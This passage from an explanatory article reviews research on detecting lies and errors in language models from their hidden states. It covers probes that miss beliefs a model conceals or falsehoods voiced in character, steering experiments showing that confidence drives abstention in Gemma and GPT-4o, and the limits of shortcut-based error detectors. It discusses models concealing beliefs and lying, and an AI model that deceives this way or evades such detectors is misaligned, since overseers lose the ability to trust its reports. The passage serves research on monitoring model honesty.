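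Only a judge that read the written reasoning did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That comparison favours the judge, since Cooney selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Still, the probes' decline shows that success on instructed lies doesn't carry over to beliefs that a model conceals for other reasons. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

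Probes can also miss false answers when a model is playing a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods. The failures were most pronounced when true and false answers came from the same character, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt.

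### From reading a signal to showing that the model uses it

Even a signal that met the other three criteria might play no part in what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. I could forecast prices accurately by reversing his tips, but my forecasts wouldn't be his beliefs, and he would go on buying the wrong stocks. Similarly, training a probe picks whatever weights predict the label, regardless of how the model uses its hidden states.

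To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers change it while the model is running and observe the effect. They might move the hidden state for a true statement towards the "false" side and see whether the model now calls the statement false. The effect they should expect depends on what the model is doing, and Herrmann and Levinstein warn that this is often unclear. For example, a liar relies on accurate beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, but uses them to say the opposite.

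For a signal of error, abstaining is a natural behaviour to examine. Ferrando and colleagues showed that familiarity signals affect whether Gemma 2 refuses to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran a similar test of confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for declining to answer. For each question they computed

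margin = probability of the best answer − probability of option 5

The researchers averaged the hidden states for 25 questions with high margins and subtracted the average for 25 with low margins, using only questions that Gemma had answered correctly. Adding this difference to the hidden states of new questions makes the model act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it does the reverse. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without any change. At the strongest settings, it declined 66.5% when they lowered confidence and 7.0% when they raised it.

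This result is less informative than it looks because the high-margin and low-margin questions used to build the vector also differed in the probability of option 5, which averaged 0.12 for one group and 0.27 for the other. Adding the vector may simply push Gemma away from option 5. In an additional analysis, a shift of probability from option 5 to the answers accounted for 67% of the effect, but the probability of option 5 is very close to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A vector built from prompts without option 5 would be a better test.

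Another of their experiments avoids this problem, though it is only correlational. They measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers before giving it the option to decline. That confidence predicted which questions it later declined, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of difficulty, which they measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly in 20 other runs. Features of the question's wording also had far less effect than confidence.

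GPT-4o made poor use of this confidence. It declined 56.6% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.90. With an AUROC that high, declining the questions on which it was least confident should have raised its accuracy above 90%.

A probe on Gemma's hidden states just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Once Kumaran and colleagues had accounted for Gemma's answer probabilities and stated confidence, the remaining information about correctness predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, essentially chance. They conclude that confidence, not privileged access to correctness, drives abstention. Stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models they tested, even though it was a worse guide to correctness than the answer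 probabilities. Human feelings of knowing can also influence behaviour without being especially accurate.

To show that a model uses knowledge of its errors, an experiment would have to focus on confident wrong answers and find a signal that distinguishes them from confident right ones. If the model uses this signal, strengthening it should make the model hedge, decline to answer or change its answer, while a random change of the same size should not. Weakening it should make the model less likely to correct itself. None of the experiments described here has done this.

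### Where a detector based on shortcuts is good enough

None of these requirements applies to someone who only wants to catch errors. If a model is bad at history, a detector that flags history questions is useful, whatever it shows about self-knowledge. With the invented model, flagging every history answer catches 70 of the 90 errors but also flags 30 of the 110 right answers. A text classifier that does as well as a probe is also more convenient, because it can flag a question before the model runs and works with models whose hidden states are not available.

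Such a detector depends on new questions resembling its training data. If a history teacher asks the service only about history, the detector flags every answer, which doesn't help the teacher choose which ones to check. The detector can also go out of date. If the developer improves the model until it gets 80% of history questions right, a text classifier trained on the old results will flag 80 right answers for every 20 errors it catches. A probe would need refitting anyway, since further training changes the hidden states.

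Unfamiliar topics are another risk, as Seo and colleagues found when they tested their probe on new ParaRel topics. The usual test also can't reveal a bias that the probe shares with the grader, such as one against long answers.

An operator can find most of these problems by having people grade a sample of answers from actual use, then computing AUROC separately for each topic and answer length. The operator needs to repeat this check whenever the model or its users change. They should also report results for confident errors about well-known subjects separately, since a detector that relies on popularity can't distinguish these errors from correct answers.
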